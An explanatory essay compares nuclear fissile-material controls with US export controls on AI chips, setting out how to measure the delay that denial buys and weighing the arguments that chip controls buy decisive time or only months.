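# How much time denial buys: fissile material and AI chips compared

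## What is denied, and two ways to measure the time bought

Denial means withholding from another state an input it needs. Governments do this through export controls, through agreements among the countries that supply the input, and sometimes by intercepting shipments. In the longest-running example, the main exporters of nuclear technology have since the 1970s restricted trade in plutonium, enriched uranium and the equipment for making them. In October 2022 the United States began something similar in artificial intelligence (AI) by restricting the sale to China of the advanced chips used to train and run AI models.

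Denying a rival fissile material or AI chips is largely meant to gain time. A rival that cannot buy the input may smuggle it, make its own or learn to manage with less, all of which takes time. For chips, estimates of the delay range from a few months to a period that could be decisive. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about factories, smugglers and software, and partly because they count different things. The second problem is easier to clear up once one knows what the two inputs are.

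### Fissile material

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms by neutrons. Even slow neutrons can split the atoms of a fissile material, and each split releases more neutrons, so a chain reaction can sustain itself. The main fissile materials used in weapons are plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU).

Neither highly enriched uranium nor plutonium can be mined ready for use. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope (variety of the atom) that a uranium weapon needs, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 per cent or more, and weapons programmes typically enrich it to at least 90 per cent. Separating the two isotopes is difficult and expensive because their chemical and physical properties are very similar. Plutonium exists in nature only in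 traces, so a state has to produce it in a reactor and then extract it from the spent fuel, which is so radioactive that the work requires heavy shielding and remote handling.

This is why making the material is the hard part of a weapons programme. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist in nuclear security, told Canadian parliamentarians that 90-plus per cent of the work and money in the Manhattan Project went on the nuclear material, and the rest on designing and building the bomb (testimony on openparliament.ca). That figure describes the first country to try, which had to invent the methods as it went. Still, *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009, updated 2024), by the American advocacy group the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes lack of weapon-usable material as the main remaining constraint on building nuclear weapons, and adds that the barrier falls as enrichment technology spreads.

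Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The agency plans inspections using the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (HEU). Both figures allow for unavoidable losses in manufacture.

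The significant quantity is best read as a working threshold that inspectors have agreed to use. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains why it is wrong to treat this as the minimum a bomb requires, as people often do. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses a figure for plutonium half as large. If the IAEA did the same, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often. The agency is already short of money, so any change to the number becomes a political dispute among its member states.

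Once a state has the material, little time remains. For planning purposes, the IAEA assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. It then allows days for turning plutonium or HEU metal into weapon components, and three to twelve months if the state starts from uranium enriched to below 20 per cent. Real programmes will often be less well prepared, but the estimates show that denial has to take effect before the material exists.

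Supplier states therefore restrict the means of producing fissile material as well as the material itself. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in 1975, a year after India exploded a nuclear device and showed how a state could misuse technology supplied for peaceful purposes. It now has 48 participating governments, including China and Russia. The group's Trigger List covers nuclear material, reactors, and the plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. A country that wants these goods must promise peaceful use and accept IAEA inspection. The Dual-Use List, adopted in 1992, covers goods with ordinary industrial uses that could also help a state build the equipment on the Trigger List itself.

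The group cannot refuse an export, because each government grants or rejects licences under its own rules. The group's guidelines are not legally binding, and it makes decisions by consensus.

### AI chips

The kind of AI model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for combining them with an input. Training sets the parameters. The computer passes text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over enormous quantities of text. Running the finished model, called inference, does not change the parameters, but the computer must work through them again for each fragment of text it produces. Most of the arithmetic in both training and inference is multiplying large grids of numbers, and an AI chip is a processor that does many of these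 multiplications at once. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first developed to draw images for video games.

AI chips supply computing power, or compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) identifies training as the most compute-intensive part of developing a model, and large-scale work often takes thousands of chips in one data centre. After training, a company can run many copies of the model at once, each of which also needs chips. A company short of chips therefore has to train smaller models, or train them later, and can run fewer copies. But it can switch chips from training to serving customers overnight, whereas a bomb programme's plutonium stays in the warhead.

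Sastry and colleagues also explain why governments that want to limit AI start with chips. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, which people can easily copy and share. A chip is an object, so its maker can decline to sell it, and officials can count how many a buyer has. The supply chain also depends on a few companies. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC prints the finest circuit patterns with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory mounted beside the processor, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. As with uranium, then, a government can withhold the product, the machines that make it, or both.

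Counting chips one by one says little, because they differ so much in speed. Analysts instead convert a stock of mixed chips into H100-equivalents (H100e): the number of Nvidia H100s, a chip of 2022, that would have the same peak arithmetic speed. US regulators have a yardstick of their own, "total processing performance" (TPP), which makes the conversion easy:

TPP = 2 × M × b

Here M is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second, in trillions, and b is the number of bits in each number it handles. The 2 is there because a multiplication and an addition count as two operations. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion steps a second on eight-bit numbers scores 2 × 1,000 × 8 = 16,000, about the same as an H100. TechCrunch's calculation, reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), agrees with this score, equating 12 million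 TPP to about 750 H100s or about 750 of the later H200s.

The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed mainly for export. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the B300, the highest-scoring Nvidia chip in its data, has 3.54 times the TPP of an H200 and 23.6 times that of an H20. An H20 is therefore worth about 0.15 H100e (3.54 / 23.6), so 100,000 H20s are equivalent to about 15,000 H100e, compared with 354,000 for the same number of B300s.

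The conversion is crude because it leaves out memory, and memory speed often limits how fast a finished model runs. The H20 has weak arithmetic performance but good memory, so 0.15 understates its value for inference.

### The American chip controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an arm of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules. The main turns since 2022 are these:

- October 2022: the Bureau began to require a licence for sales to China of any chip that both scored 4,800 TPP or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The rule stopped sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia replied with the A800 and H800, nearly identical chips with slower connections, which it could still sell there.
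- October 2023: the Bureau tightened the test, and the A800 and H800 fell under the ban too. That left the H20 as the fastest Nvidia chip on offer to Chinese buyers.
- April 2025: the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China as well.
- December 2025: the government changed direction and agreed to exports of the far faster H200 to approved customers, on condition that it collects 25 per cent of the sales.
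- November 2026: the Bureau tightened again. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies with American headquarters, and a licence for chips in data centres that rent out large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

The most recent change to the controls is a rule announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), dated November 15. The rule took effect four days later. It also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that the government had announced it would not enforce, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A 2024 regulation extended the controls to high-bandwidth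 memory (HBM).

Del Sozzo and colleagues turn these changes into ratios. While the H20 was the best chip that Nvidia could export to China, the best chip available in the United States had 23.6 times its TPP. Access to the H200 cut the ratio to 3.54. The ratios are smaller for TPP per dollar, at 5.16 for the H20 and 2.57 for the H200, so a buyer barred from the best chips can make up part of the loss by buying more of the weaker ones, given enough money. Both sets of ratios assume that the controls work and that nobody else sells comparable chips.

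A ceiling of this kind also becomes more restrictive over time. In the same data, the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubles about every 1.43 years, so a country limited to one year's chip falls behind by another factor of two in speed per chip each time. How far its AI models fall behind is a separate question, and answering it requires a definition of "behind".

### Delay and lag

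The obvious end point for measuring a delay to a nuclear programme is the first weapon. People may disagree about whether that means the first test or the first significant quantity of material, but both are definite end points. The amount of material required also stays fixed. The IAEA set the significant quantity for HEU at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in its first safeguards glossary, in 1980, and still uses that figure. A newcomer doesn't need more material for its first weapon when the United States or Russia builds better warheads.

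AI has no agreed endpoint, since a better model can always be built. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, grant that both technologies depend on finite physical inputs, but one difference they identify is that AI's advantages "don't plateau". Analysts therefore tend to compare a country with the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence at a given date, and report its lag, which is the number of months its best model trails the leading country's on the same tests. In principle, they can calculate the lag by finding when the leader first reached the score of the follower's best model today and counting the months since.

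A delay is how much later a state reaches a given capability than it would have without denial. Nobody can look up when China would have trained a certain model if Nvidia had been free to sell it H100s, or when a country under nuclear sanctions would have built its bomb without them. The date without denial is counterfactual, so people can only estimate the delay.

Two hypothetical states, A and B, show how much the two measures can differ. Each trails the leader by eight months when denial begins and by the same eight months three years later. A newspaper would probably report that the controls had made no difference in either case.

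State A was catching up fast. It had plenty of engineers, money and electricity, and was short only of chips. Without denial, it would have drawn level with the leader and then gone four months ahead. State B's companies imitate the leader. They wait for it to release a model, study it, train their own on its outputs (a technique known as distillation), and have an equivalent after eight months. This takes few chips, and more chips would not have made them faster, because they cannot copy a model before it exists.

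Suppose the leader reaches some capability in January 2030.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the capability | September 2030 | September 2030 |
| Would have reached it without denial | September 2029 | September 2030 |
| Lag behind the leader | 8 months | 8 months |
| Delay from denial | 12 months | none |

The arithmetic behind the table is short. If denial does not alter the leader's own date, then

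delay = lag with denial − lag without denial

For state A, the delay is 8 − (−4) = 12 months, where −4 represents the four-month lead it would have had without denial. For state B, it is 8 − 8 = 0 months. An observed lag gives only the first term, so we cannot infer the delay from a small or steady lag without a justified estimate of the second term, the lag without denial.

The condition about the leader matters because denial can also change the leader's pace. It might speed the leader up, since chips that Nvidia is barred from selling abroad can go to American companies instead, or slow it down, if Nvidia loses revenue that would have paid for its next design. Suppose state B's companies work independently, and denial brings the leader to the capability three months sooner while B arrives when it would have anyway. The lag grows from eight months to eleven, but the delay is zero. A longer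 lag therefore doesn't prove that denial has slowed the state it targets.

The delay for AI also depends on which capability one picks, whereas the delay to a first nuclear weapon is a single number, even if nobody knows it exactly. Denial might slow a state very little in producing a model that answers questions well, and a good deal more in running a hundred thousand copies of one, because running them takes so many chips. The compute that a given capability requires falls as methods improve, while the 25-kilogram threshold stays fixed, so a stock of chips that is too small for a task this year may be enough two years later.

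To tell state A from state B, we would need evidence of how each would have progressed without the controls, such as how quickly it was closing the gap before they began, or whether its companies would use extra chips to pursue good ideas or leave them idle. Either kind of evidence would help to fill in the counterfactual row of the table, which cannot be filled in from test scores.

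## The case that denying chips can buy decisive time

Supporters of strict chip controls think the controls can hold China back for a long time, perhaps long enough to decide which country leads in AI. Very few companies can make advanced chips, so a handful of governments can withhold them. Each new generation of models takes more computing power than the last, so a country that cannot buy enough chips falls further behind every year. China still gets some compute through smugglers and cloud companies, but supporters think governments could stop most of this if they tried. Any of these claims could turn out to be wrong.

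Some supporters also find encouragement in the history of uranium.

### The uranium analogy

Sastry and colleagues set out the analogy in an appendix. Mines and mills produce a uranium concentrate called yellowcake, which an enrichment plant turns into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. In the AI version, factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train a model above or below some level of capability. Both processes are slow and expensive, and outsiders could in principle monitor them. Both lead to products with safe and dangerous uses.

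The match is inexact, as they point out, because a chip does the processing and data is the material it processes. A chip is therefore closer to a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, and a data centre is closer to an enrichment plant. The corrected comparison suits an argument about time, because a state's enrichment capacity largely determines its "breakout time", the minimum time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. Similarly, a company with a quarter of the chips needs roughly four times as long for the same training run.

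Other differences weaken the analogy. Chips are not radioactive, so customs officers cannot find them with radiation detectors, and inspectors cannot measure them with the techniques they use on uranium and plutonium. Highly enriched uranium also has fairly few uses, whereas a capable model has a great many, so having a model reveals less about intentions.

The most serious difference is that people can copy a trained model. A bomb design is useless as a weapon without fissile material, which is why the spread of design information has often not been enough for proliferation. But someone who downloads a model's published parameters, or weights, doesn't need the large amount of compute used to train it. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel. They conclude that developers need strong cybersecurity, and that governments should act before dangerous models' weights are widely available.

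They still find the nuclear record encouraging because few states have acquired the bomb and no terrorist group has used one. They give the control regime "some credit" for this, but note that North Korea built up its arsenal partly through illegal procurement networks.

### Who should go without chips

People who compare AI chips to uranium do not all want to deny chips to the same buyers. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call uranium the "linchpin" of atomic power and give AI chips a similar weight. They want to keep chips from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. To restrain rival great powers, they rely mainly on deterrence, in which each state knows that a bid for AI dominance would provoke others to sabotage its data centres. They support treating chips like fissile material but do not forecast how long denial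 would delay China.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, on the American decision to allow H200 exports to China: "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." The comparison is loose, because an H200 is a machine for making and running models. If a chip resembles a centrifuge, selling centrifuges would be a closer parallel.

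Amodei's claim about timing matters more to the case. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says China is several years behind the United States in producing frontier chips in quantity, and he thinks the critical period for building very powerful AI will probably fall within those years. On this view, denial only has to last until that period ends, because he expects powerful AI to help build its successors and so make an early lead hard to overturn. If powerful AI arrives much later than he expects, China may have its own chips by then.

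Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the controls. The company's Tarun Chhabra made a similar case to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, testifying that access to chips and chipmaking tools is the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra 2025). The word "controllable" is important because China also has engineers, energy and capital, which Washington has little control over.

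### Few suppliers

Chips may be easier to control than nuclear goods because fewer companies make them. According to a 2019 handbook cited by Sastry and colleagues, each of the dual-use goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Some steps in making an AI chip depend on one company, such as ASML, whose extreme-ultraviolet machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. In 2020, TSMC had about 90 per cent of the market for making other companies' chips at the most advanced sizes, and Samsung had the rest. New competitors would need a great deal of money and time, so a buyer these companies turn away has few alternatives.

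The handbook's figures describe a mature nuclear market, so they cannot show whether chip supply is more concentrated than nuclear supply was in the 1950s and 1960s, when several of today's nuclear states built their first weapons.

A concentrated supply chain also gives power to every government that hosts part of it, and the United States hosts only some of the companies. *AI and the American Dream*, David Feith's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee (Feith 2026), presents the extreme-ultraviolet machines as the controls' clearest success. American coordination with the Netherlands since 2019 has helped to keep China from making the most advanced chips at scale. But Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, complains that Dutch and Japanese companies still sell China other chipmaking equipment, along with parts and servicing.

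This part of the case fails if China can make good chips in large numbers. Feith thinks it is far from doing so, citing an estimate that Huawei will produce 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Sastry and colleagues suggest that the controls may encourage a supply chain without American parts. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without facing comparable controls, so it would have pursued self-sufficiency in chips anyway. That is a fair answer about China's motive, but the same industries are also evidence of how well Chinese companies can catch up.

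### A growing requirement

The compute needed to stay at the AI frontier keeps rising, while the amount of fissile material needed for a first weapon is fixed. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months between 2010 and early 2023. Performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers got most of the growth by spending more to buy more chips.

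Suppose that the largest training runs keep growing at this pace, fourfold a year. Suppose also that the best chips go on doubling in speed every 1.43 years, the trend in Nvidia's products that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured. Two countries begin with 100,000 chips each. One can always buy the newest chip, and the other can never buy anything better than today's. To keep up with the largest runs, they would need:

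| Years from now | Country buying the newest chips | Country held to today's chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 250,000 | 400,000 |
| 2 | 610,000 | 1.6 million |
| 3 | 1.5 million | 6.4 million |

After three years, the second country needs more than four times as many chips as its rival, even though its own chips have not got worse. It also has to find the electricity to run them.

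*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, applies similar reasoning to real stocks. It forecast that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China about 4.6 million. The American lead in computing power would be larger than this three-to-one ratio, because American chips are faster on average. The forecast leaves out smuggled chips, which would add to China's total. About 2.7 million of the Chinese chips would be ones that Nvidia had modified to comply with the controls, so more than half of the expected stock would have reached China legally. Much of that 2.7 million was projected sales of the H20, which the American government blocked for part of 2025.

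CSIS concedes that these totals do not decide the matter. China needs only one laboratory with enough chips in one place, and it could probably already match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips. It might keep pace for a while as the runs grew to several hundred thousand. But by 2030 a single leading model may take millions of chips to train, up from roughly 25,000 for GPT-4. CSIS argues that a collection of smuggled, modified and home-made chips would then "hit a wall", so controls that appear to be failing now could still succeed by the end of the decade.

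Amodei argues in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that access to chips still matters as better methods reduce the compute needed for any given capability, because developers spend the savings on better models. He wrote it in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model. If a new method halves the cost of a model that can do 40 per cent of some set of coding tasks, from $10 million to $5 million, a company will usually still spend the $10 million and get a better model. He expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything to require millions of chips and most probably arrive in 2026 or 2027.

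This answer works for the frontier, but a country following behind can settle for an older capability and reach it for less money. Amodei guessed that the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year. If that is right, a company that learned the same methods could afford to match today's leading model in about a year with a quarter of the leader's budget, or in about two years with a sixteenth. A company that cannot buy newer chips would take somewhat longer, since some of the savings come from hardware. For denial to keep lengthening the delay, the shortfall in compute has to keep growing.

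The leaders' advantage will stop growing if they stop scaling up. Sastry and colleagues calculate that on past trends the largest training run would cost about 2.2 per cent of American GDP in 2032, close to the annual cost of the Apollo programme. Investors would pay that only for enormous returns. The case would also weaken if extra compute stopped producing much better models, or if Chinese companies could reproduce the improvement by training on a leading model's outputs. Amodei gave a testable version of the case in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, when he said that whether Chinese companies keep making models near the frontier depends on their getting chips at a much larger scale than before.

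### Leaks as failures of enforcement

Feith does not deny that a lot of compute reaches China. He says that export controls will preserve the American advantage only if the government maintains them, and for each of the main leaks he names a bill before Congress meant to address it.

| Leak | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| Licensed sales of capable chips | AI Overwatch Act: limits in statute, and notice to Congress before sensitive licences |
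| Smuggling | Chip Security Act: chipmakers must add technical measures that detect diversion |
| Renting chips through the cloud | Remote Access Security Act: extends export-control law to remote use |
| Chipmaking machines from allied countries | MATCH Act: pressure on Japan and the Netherlands to align, with American authority over some foreign products as a fallback |
| Training on the outputs of American models | Deterring American AI Model Theft Act: identifies those responsible and shares information with developers |

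The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of November 2026 has since restricted some cloud rental, which supports the idea that governments can close leaks once they decide to. But governments also open leaks, as when the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. That apparently left Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia free to buy Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. The Bureau published guidance against this a year later. Feith regards these episodes as poor policy and thinks better policy would fix the problem. A sceptic could reply that a system needing constant repair will always leak somewhere, and it is hard to say what evidence would prove either view wrong.

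Claims about how many chips can be smuggled are easier to test. Amodei argued in 2025 that the controls were never meant to stop a few tens of thousands of chips. He wrote that a billion dollars of trade can stay hidden but ten billion is hard to hide, and that a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. If the upper end is right, they have already smuggled roughly the quantity Amodei thought might be difficult.

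### Limiting scale rather than dates

Lennart Heim, who co-led the 2024 paper with Sastry, and others make a version of the case that holds even if Chinese models match American ones. They argue that denial mainly limits how many models a country can train and how many copies it can run, and has much less effect on when the country first matches a particular model.

The 2024 paper provides much of the basis for this argument. Running one copy of a large model might take only a few dozen chips, but serving many users takes thousands. Nvidia and Amazon each estimated that running models made up 80 per cent or more of AI computing work. Developers with more compute can also run more experiments. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if AI systems can do the work of skilled employees, a nation's power will depend on how many chips it has to run them as well as on how capable the systems are.

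Suppose that both countries have the same model, and that each copy needs 40 chips. If the CSIS forecast for 2025 were right, all the chips in the United States could run about 358,000 copies at once, and all the chips in China about 115,000. In practice, nobody would devote every chip to one model, and the chips differ in speed. Still, the United States would have about three times as many artificial workers as China, even with no lag between their models.

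This version of the argument holds even if Chinese models score well on tests, but it makes sales of the H20 matter more. Feith and Amodei both object to selling the chip to China, partly because it is useful for running models. If denial works by limiting scale, a control that blocks the best training chips but allows large sales of H20s is aimed at the wrong thing.

The argument also depends on harm or advantage growing with the number of model copies. That seems likely for factory work or software development, but Sastry and colleagues warn that a model able to design a dangerous virus could do great damage from a single small deployment, because its user can send the design anywhere. A few dozen chips might be enough for such a deployment.

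## The case that denying chips buys only months

Critics of the chip controls doubt that governments can keep compute from China for long. Chinese companies can smuggle chips, rent them abroad, get more out of weaker ones or buy from Huawei, and the critics think closing one of these routes mostly shifts buyers to another. Some also think the controls help Huawei by sending it Nvidia's former customers. These arguments imply a short delay, perhaps a few months, but the critics rarely give a number.

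### No counterpart to plutonium

The critics mainly argue that AI has no excludable input. Economists call a good excludable if whoever holds it can keep other people from using it, as with a theatre seat but not a joke.

Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology make this claim in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), an essay for the website AI Frontiers. They describe the nuclear regime as "essentially an export cartel" that lets some countries have nuclear material for energy and refuses it to those that want weapons. Such a cartel works only if its members control something others cannot get elsewhere.

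They think plutonium and enriched uranium meet this test. Compute is the closest equivalent in AI, but they think it fails the test. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China despite tight controls. Horowitz and Kahn expect the dominance of TSMC, ASML and Nvidia to be temporary, because Chinese companies have strong economic reasons to catch up, and slightly less advanced expertise is already spreading. Better methods also reduce the compute a developer needs, and anyone can copy a trained model.

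They name two other differences. AI is useful almost everywhere, whereas the most important political use of fission is the bomb. AI's strategic value also grows gradually, while a bomb's arrives all at once. These differences suggest that many states could do without frontier AI. If open models close behind the frontier are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, a state has much less reason to stockpile controlled chips.

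Because AI chips are useful, they have millions of legitimate buyers. That makes them harder to police than plutonium, and anyone who makes a substitute stands to earn far more. But a country that wants to use AI throughout its economy also needs many more chips to run it, so a shortage hurts more.

The contrast with plutonium is also less sharp than Horowitz and Kahn suggest. They argue that nuclear technology is excludable because its raw materials are scarce and geographically concentrated, but the main obstacle is the plant that makes weapons material. A state with uranium, engineers and enough time can build one without the cartel's permission. The same is true of chips, so what matters in both cases is how long the work takes.

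A better contrast for the critics is which countries belong to the supplier cartel. Horowitz and Kahn say the nuclear regime relies on a "unique global consensus on nuclear dangers", and the Nuclear Suppliers Group includes both China and Russia. The chip controls have no such consensus, and their main target, China, is also the country most likely to become a rival supplier.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear materials, because it looked like an attempt to lock in American dominance. They expect rivals to see similar AI proposals the same way.

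Hatz finds that critics of the analogy often raise the same objections as Horowitz and Kahn and add others, such as the large role of private companies and the difficulty of detecting AI. She still thinks the comparison is useful, partly because it can show when a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

How well chips can be denied also depends on the target, because China can build its own chip factories and a terrorist group cannot. Dan Hendrycks, who wants to keep chips from terrorists and pariah states, told the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news outlet, that restricting other superpowers "seems harder" and is not the purpose of non-proliferation.

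### Ways round a single control

The London think tank Chatham House argued in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that "any single point of control will be circumvented". It expects smuggling to grow with demand, and notes that brokers and resellers have helped the spyware trade expand despite export controls. It also argues that developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and design, and that countries now compete over how widely they use AI, for which smaller models are often enough.

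Its main example is DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable model it credits to better memory management and synthetic data rather than the most advanced chips. But DeepSeek used the H800, which was nearly the same as the H100 and still allowed under the first American rule. The example is better evidence that the first rule was badly drawn than that chips do not matter.

DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has complained that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The remark appears in *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research centre. Chatham House also accepts that the controls limit the compute available to Chinese companies.

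According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), excluding a buyer properly would require the government to check who uses a chip and for what after the sale, detect diversion through other countries, and stop barred buyers from renting equivalent compute or assembling it from weaker chips. The controls do none of this by themselves, although the November 2026 rule now covers some cloud rental.

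In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, examined Hunyuan-Large, a model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent said it had trained the model on H20s, weaker chips that were still legal to export at the time. The researchers found that the published training code was consistent with Nvidia data-centre chips, and they listed the methods that had made up for the weaker hardware. Tencent used less precise numbers to speed up multiplication, split the model across many chips, and chose a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text.

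They conclude that chip controls are "leaky proxies". The American government cares about what a model can do, but it regulates chips by their speed, and better software weakens the link between the two. Each new threshold also gives Nvidia a reason to design a chip just below it. Nvidia did this even with graphics cards for gamers, because China's market for gaming hardware was worth about $33 billion in 2023.

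The case study does not show how much time the controls bought. Gupta and colleagues compared Hunyuan-Large only with other models that anyone could download, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, so Hunyuan-Large may still have trailed the strongest American models. They do not report how many H20s Tencent used or how long training took. They rate the H20 at 75 percent of an H100's performance, whereas the regulators' formula gives about 15 percent. If their figure is right, the rule still allowed a nearly first-rate chip, and a stricter rule might have worked better. If the lower figure is right, Tencent either used many more chips or gained a lot of performance from its software.

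### A protected market for substitutes

Another argument is that denial buys less time because it helps Chinese suppliers catch up. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to accept slower chips with unreliable software. If Washington bans the Nvidia chips, that company has to buy from Huawei or another domestic supplier. The supplier then has revenue to spend on its next design and customers who find the faults in the current one. Gupta and colleagues thought software would be the biggest hurdle for Chinese chips, and software tends to improve with use.

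Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of this view. In May 2025 he said the controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to move faster (Fortune, 2025). A year later he said the ban on Nvidia "left a vacuum" for them to fill, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says US Chip Restrictions Helped Chinese AI Companies*. He also claimed that China no longer needs American chips, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*.

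Nvidia has billions of dollars at stake. It wrote down its chip inventory by $5.5 billion after the United States began requiring licences for the H20, according to Dyos (2025), in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*. Even in the three months to July 2026, customers headquartered in China accounted for $7.9 billion, about 8 per cent, of its revenue, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang's Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). Huang's interest doesn't make him wrong, but his claim that China has all the chips it needs is convenient for a company that wants to sell it more. If the claim were true, new sales would add little to China's abilities, and there would probably be few Chinese buyers.

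China's reported limits on buying Nvidia chips complicate the argument. BGR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims The Company Now Has 'Zero Percent'* describes a Chinese list of approved chip suppliers, reported in December 2025, that included Huawei but not Nvidia. A month later China reportedly let large companies buy 400,000 H200s, but officials told them to buy only when necessary. In April 2026 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Nvidia had yet to sell any, and blamed Chinese officials who wanted to keep investment at home. A source told Reuters that the contracts were too restrictive.

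The Chinese government now itself protects the market, and American permission to sell may not end that protection. Huang seems to recognise this. According to Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma*, he called the American policy a mistake that is "hard to unwind".

In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, acknowledges that Beijing has spent billions on domestic chips, including a $47 billion fund launched in 2024, and steers companies away from Nvidia. But he still blames Washington, arguing that its controls push the same companies towards local suppliers and so help build the rival the United States fears. He also thinks AI companies that support the controls want protection from competition. Anthropic is open to that charge, and Nvidia is open to the charge that it opposes the controls out of self-interest.

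China had reasons to make its own chips before the export controls of 2022. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) points out that China's 2016 national science plan made technological self-reliance a priority. The controls could still have sped up the effort by pushing Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, but nobody can observe how many would have switched without them.

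Jin and colleagues looked for a response in software instead, counting how often developers copied AI projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in the weeks around four American policy decisions between 2022 and 2024. Copying of language-model projects rose by 0.143 copies per project per week in the Chinese group and 0.012 in the American one. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that use less compute.

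This fits the idea that denial encourages alternatives, but the measurement is rough. The researchers assigned developers to countries by the hour they were active and counted 18 hours of the day as China's, so the Chinese group probably includes many people elsewhere. They call the result an association and do not claim causation. One of the two senior researchers works at a business school in Beijing, and China would benefit if Washington concluded that its controls backfire. The other works part-time at Google, which competes with Chinese developers.

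Some American technology analysts who lack Nvidia's direct stake hold the same view. The ICLE brief quotes Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, and Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Both think the restrictions will strengthen Chinese chipmakers in the long run. Patel adds that China wins unless AI does something important soon.

### How long is the window?

Denial can cause a delay even when an input is not perfectly excludable. Horowitz and Kahn accept this, writing that export controls give the controlling country "a window of time before competitors catch up". They object only to the idea that controls can lock a technology down completely. They do not estimate the window's length, and neither do Chatham House or Gupta and colleagues.

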